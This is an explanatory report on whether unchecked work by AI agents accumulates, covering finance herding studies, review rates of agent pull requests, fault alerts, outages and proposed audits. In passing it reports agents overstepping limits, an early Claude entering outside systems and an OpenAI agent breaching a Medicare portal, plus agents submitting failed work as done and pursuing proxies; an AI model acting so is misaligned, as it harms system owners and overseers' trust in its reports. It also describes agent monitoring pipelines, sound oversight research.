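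The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, has raised similar concerns about firms depending on a few AI suppliers. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were only beginning to monitor AI use and lacked good data. A regulator that doesn't know which firms rely on which models can't tell whether 1,000 firms are closer to running separate programs or one shared program.

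The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. It also found signs that AI-driven funds traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which might mean that they sold together. The evidence comes from a small group of funds, and people panicked that month too. The IMF advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether their circuit breakers and other safeguards could cope with AI-driven trading.

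People are a poor standard of independence because they often copy each other. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote of the bankers before 2008 that "too many of them were thinking alike". AI agents could make markets steadier if they copied each other less than people do, and there is some experimental evidence that they would.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models follow the crowd when they trade. They had models play a trading game that earlier researchers had used with human professionals. Each player receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what the previous players did. The models relied more on their own clues than people had and were less likely to follow the crowd, although they could be induced to follow it when they were instructed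 to maximise profit and following was the best way to do so.

The game gave each player a different clue, but real trading agents may read the same news at the same moment. Two copies of a model may then sell together without either imitating the other. The experiment is good evidence against herding, but weaker evidence against the shared-model problem that concerns the Bank of England.

Putting many firms' agents under common control could raise or lower the risk. In one version of Pinter's model, a single AI controller directs the agents of many firms. It accounts for how pursuing a proxy makes a common disaster more likely for all its firms, which a separate agent would ignore. But it also accounts for the fall in the firms' wage bills when their agents do less useful work, which makes pursuing the proxy less costly. Depending on which effect is stronger, the agents may do more or less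 useful work than they would under separate control.

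## Whether unchecked work by AI agents is piling up in software

If unchecked errors are accumulating anywhere, software is the most likely place, because AI agents do more work there than in any other field. Software is also unusually easy to check. Compilers reject some mistakes at once, companies run thousands of automatic tests, and developers can look up when each line changed. Hidden errors accumulating in software would therefore be a bad sign for fields with slower checks, such as pension forecasting, but a decline in those errors would be much weaker evidence about such fields.

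### How much code agents write

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The figure was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. Google hasn't explained whether it counts lines, suggestions or finished changes. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20% to 30% in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

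The share is much smaller in public code. In February 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That figure doesn't include changes written by other coding agents.

Volume may matter more than share. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumes each line is as good as it used to be, which a sceptic would want to check.

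People are still involved in most of this work. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

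These figures measure involvement, which doesn't always include checking the work. An engineer who tells an agent what to build has steered it, even if nobody reads the 2,000 lines of code it writes.

### How much of it a person reads

On GitHub, programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which others can comment on before somebody merges it into the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects, including 5,574 by people. Its percentages imply these shares:

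| Review received | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| From AI only | 41% | 35% |
| From at least one person | 30% | 31% |

A person therefore took part in reviewing about three in ten changes, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Projects that skip reviews of agents' work seem to skip reviews of people's work too. But a person who writes a change has at least thought about it, while an unreviewed change by an agent may have had no human reader at all. Whoever assigned the task could still have looked at the change without leaving a comment.

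Even the 30% figure probably overstates how much people check, because it counts someone who types "fix the failing test" as a participant. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

Established projects may check agents' work more often. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, found that 45.5% of merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer in projects owned by an organisation or starred by at least ten users. The sample contained only 268 pull requests, so even if it was random, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

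Projects also seem to review riskier changes more often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. Those projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of their changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for people's changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. Over the period, projects reviewed a growing share of agents' changes, but still a smaller share than of people's changes.

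Leaving tests unread is riskier than it looks, because later changes have to pass those tests. If an agent at the railway wrote a refund test that accepted any amount, any later change that miscalculated refunds would still pass it.

All these counts depend on knowing whether a person or an agent wrote the code. *3100 Opinions* classifies authors by their accounts, so it counts an agent's work as human if a person submits it under their own name. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a small financial technology company, asked the company's two engineers whether they could tell when an agent had prepared a change submitted from a colleague's account. If they can't, outside researchers are unlikely to be able to.

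AI companies also use software to monitor their agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor examines every action before it happens. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they would probably not flag an ordinary bug.

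### How long review takes

In every month that *3100 Opinions* covered, the median agent pull request took less time to merge than the median human one. Time to merge doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the change, because a change can wait three days for a reviewer who then looks at it for two minutes.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. Pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be merged if they came from people, but less likely if they came from agents. One explanation is that reviewers help a colleague fix a flawed change but give up on an agent's. If so, many of the ag
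ents' changes that get merged attracted little discussion. But the finding is only a correlation, and obviously correct changes need little discussion.

Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that the bottleneck on her team moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Unchecked work forms a visible queue if a team waits for its reviewers, but undetected errors accumulate if the team merges without waiting.

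In August 2025, METR began a follow-up to its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The follow-up involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Each developer listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
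| Ten from the original trial, follow-up | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited, follow-up | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero change. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers running several agents at once also struggled to record their time.

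People's own estimates are higher. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed before.

A speed-up could come from better AI or from less careful checking, and a trial that measures only time can't show which. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. To learn whether they had saved time by leaving errors in the code, METR would have to examine it again months later.

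### Whether agents' code has more faults

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared AI-generated code with matched human code using a static analyser, a program that checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. AI code triggered 10.04 alerts per thousand lines, and human code triggered 13.56. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. AI code did worse than human code in C and about equally well in C# and JavaScript.

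These results contradict the idea that agents write unusually bad code, but the total number of alerts could still grow. At the alert rates in this study, a company that merged eight times as much code as before would have about 5.9 times as many alerts and 7.9 times as many high-risk ones. Some of the extra lines may come from wordier code that does the same job, which would make the alert rate per line misleadingly low.

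A code analyser also raises alerts only for patterns it is built to detect. It can flag a password left in the code, but not a refund formula that uses last year's rules. Comparisons based on alerts therefore leave out the errors that no tool flags, which are the most likely to stay hidden.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites more worrying figures from earlier work. Wessling reported that 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 AI-attributed files from public projects and found a recognised type of weakness in 12.1% of them. Neither result can show that switching to AI made software less safe, because there is no matching figure for human code.

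Agents also submit work that doesn't solve the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but passed an outside test in only 44% of its attempts, so a company that treated submission as success would have accepted failed work more than half the time. Automatic tests caught these failures without anybody reading the code, which is a good argument for using them.

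Agents' code can sometimes be checked thoroughly against a trusted older version. Google's agents replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder with code in Rust, a language designed to avoid memory errors, and the new version produced identical video. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) also reports that agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. That code was still going through audits, tests and review in October. Such rewrites could remove errors left by human programmers, and Google is holding the new code back until it has checked it.

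### Bug reports that outrun the people who fix them

AI has also changed how people find old errors. At first, it brought a flood of false reports to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI "slop". Only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so his team had to investigate about 20 reports for each real one. Senders could produce a report in minutes.

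By 2026 AI was finding many real flaws in software. Microsoft's November 2026 security release dealt with 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The research firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and one of its researchers attributed most of the increase to AI.

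A valid report reduces the number of undiscovered flaws, but the reported flaw remains until someone fixes it. If a project receives 30 valid reports a month and its maintainers can fix 20, it will have a backlog of 120 known flaws after a year. Attackers may find the same flaws with the same tools. Better AI checkers therefore shift part of the problem from finding errors to fixing them, and most of the people who fix them already had full schedules.

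Many of these flaws are probably older than AI agents, since the affected programs include long-established ones such as PHP, which runs websites around the world. They show that programmers had left many undetected errors in software without using AI.

### Hurried patches and outages

A patch closes a security hole but can break the system it protects. Testing takes time, and attackers may start using a newly published flaw within days. An organisation with a thousand patches to install has to decide which to test properly and which to rush.

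The Associated Press suggested a link between this pressure and a series of outages in November 2026. Its story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), covers failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), among others. AI had helped reveal serious flaws in PHP, and organisations were rushing to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had not come back up after patching.

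The official explanations for the other outages are more ordinary. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) lists a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a faulty internal update at Apple. The Transportation Department blamed the FAA's failure on a router that flooded the air traffic network while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre. The government found no sign that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them.

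Microsoft's outage came from what the company called a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The defect brought services down in November, when traffic surged while server capacity was reduced. As at Knight Capital, the fault did not show up when the software was first installed. Microsoft didn't explain what the fix was for, and said that AI and agents had not caused the outage. The case shows that a software error can stay hidden for months, but gives no reason to blame an agent.

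The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quotes The Washington Sun's stronger claim that attempts to fix flaws found by AI caused most of the failures. Clayton's statement supports this for one agency. To show that it holds for the other organisations, investigators would need to know which patches each had installed, why, and whether it had cut its usual tests. The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that the week was probably the worst for outages in 13 years, but investigators would also have to consider whether the outages coincided by chance.

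### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon has had to answer more directly for AI in its own operations. In December 2025, a disruption affected a tool that shows its cloud customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed an employee's mistake with access permissions, which it said could have happened with any developer tool. No customer contacted the company about the disruption, but Amazon still began requiring peer review for access to live systems. Defenders of market discipline would predict roughly this response, since the firm added a check after a small loss instead of waiting for a large one.

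Several outages hit Amazon's shopping site within a week in March 2026. Amazon says that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The tool's advice could affect the live system only through the engineer, who didn't notice that it was out of date.

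Press reports conflict with parts of this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw an internal document that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. The reference was deleted before the meeting the document was prepared for. CNBC reported that a senior manager wanted "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

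Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. But as Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes, the company released no data that outsiders could analyse. A fair comparison requires the number of changes made with and without AI, as well as the number of incidents. Suppose six of a company's 800 AI-assisted changes cause outages, as do four of its 200 other changes. AI is involved in most of the outages, but the failure rate is 0.75% for AI-assisted changes and 2% for the others. Amazon presumably has the records to do this calculation.

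### How late some agent incidents came to light

Some errors by AI agents have stayed hidden for months, even at the companies that build the agents. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an early version of Claude had entered outside systems during tests in January. The company didn't discover this until August, although it had already done one review, according to the Israeli news site ynet. But at OpenAI, monitoring software detected one agent's unwanted activity within minutes.

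People affected by an error may have to wait to hear of it even after a company knows. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. For the portal's owner, the error was latent for those three months, though OpenAI may have noticed it much sooner.

Both companies have strong reasons to watch their agents closely. An ordinary deployer with fewer specialists might discover a similar incident later or not at all. We can't tell from the disclosed cases how common that is.

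### What would show a growing stock

The studies of agents' code mostly measure how many errors slip through, not how long they stay hidden. Agents are producing more code, it has roughly as many high-risk alerts per line as human code, and in the public samples people review fewer than half of the agents' changes. More new errors are therefore likely entering software than before. The total number of errors may not be growing, however, because AI is also finding old ones at a record rate.

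An audit could show fairly directly whether unchecked work by AI agents is piling up in software. A company would pick a random sample of changes that it merged at least six months ago and pay experts to look for faults that nobody has reported. Suppose they find eight faults in a sample of 400 changes, drawn from a total of 20,000. If the experts catch half of all faults, the 20,000 changes contain about 800 unreported ones. Repeating the audit every quarter would show whether the number was rising.

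Two experts can estimate how many faults they miss by examining the same code separately. Suppose the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with ten found by both. The second expert found half of the first one's faults, so those 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25 different faults, leaving about five that both missed. The estimate is too low if both overlook the same kinds of error, so two AI reviewers with shared blind spots would be a poor choice for this test.

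Companies can also use the dates in their code records to measure delay. The average age of newly discovered bugs would be misleading, because it rises when an AI tool digs up a flaw from 2005, which is good news. It is better to follow all the code merged in one period. In this invented example, the figures are faults per thousand changes:

| Code merged in | Faults found in the first 6 months | Faults found in months 7 to 12 |
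|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 20 | 5 |
| Second half of 2025 | 12 | 14 |

The newer code had slightly more faults, but they took longer to appear, so a manager who looked only at the first six months would think that quality had improved by 40%. It is too early to apply this test to code that agents wrote in late 2026, because each group needs at least a year of observation.

Measuring systemic risk would also require looking across companies. When someone finds a fault in agent-written code, researchers could search for the same fault in other projects. The owners of two affected projects can each fix it, but if one model has written the fault into 5,000 projects, a single attack could exploit them all before most owners install a patch.
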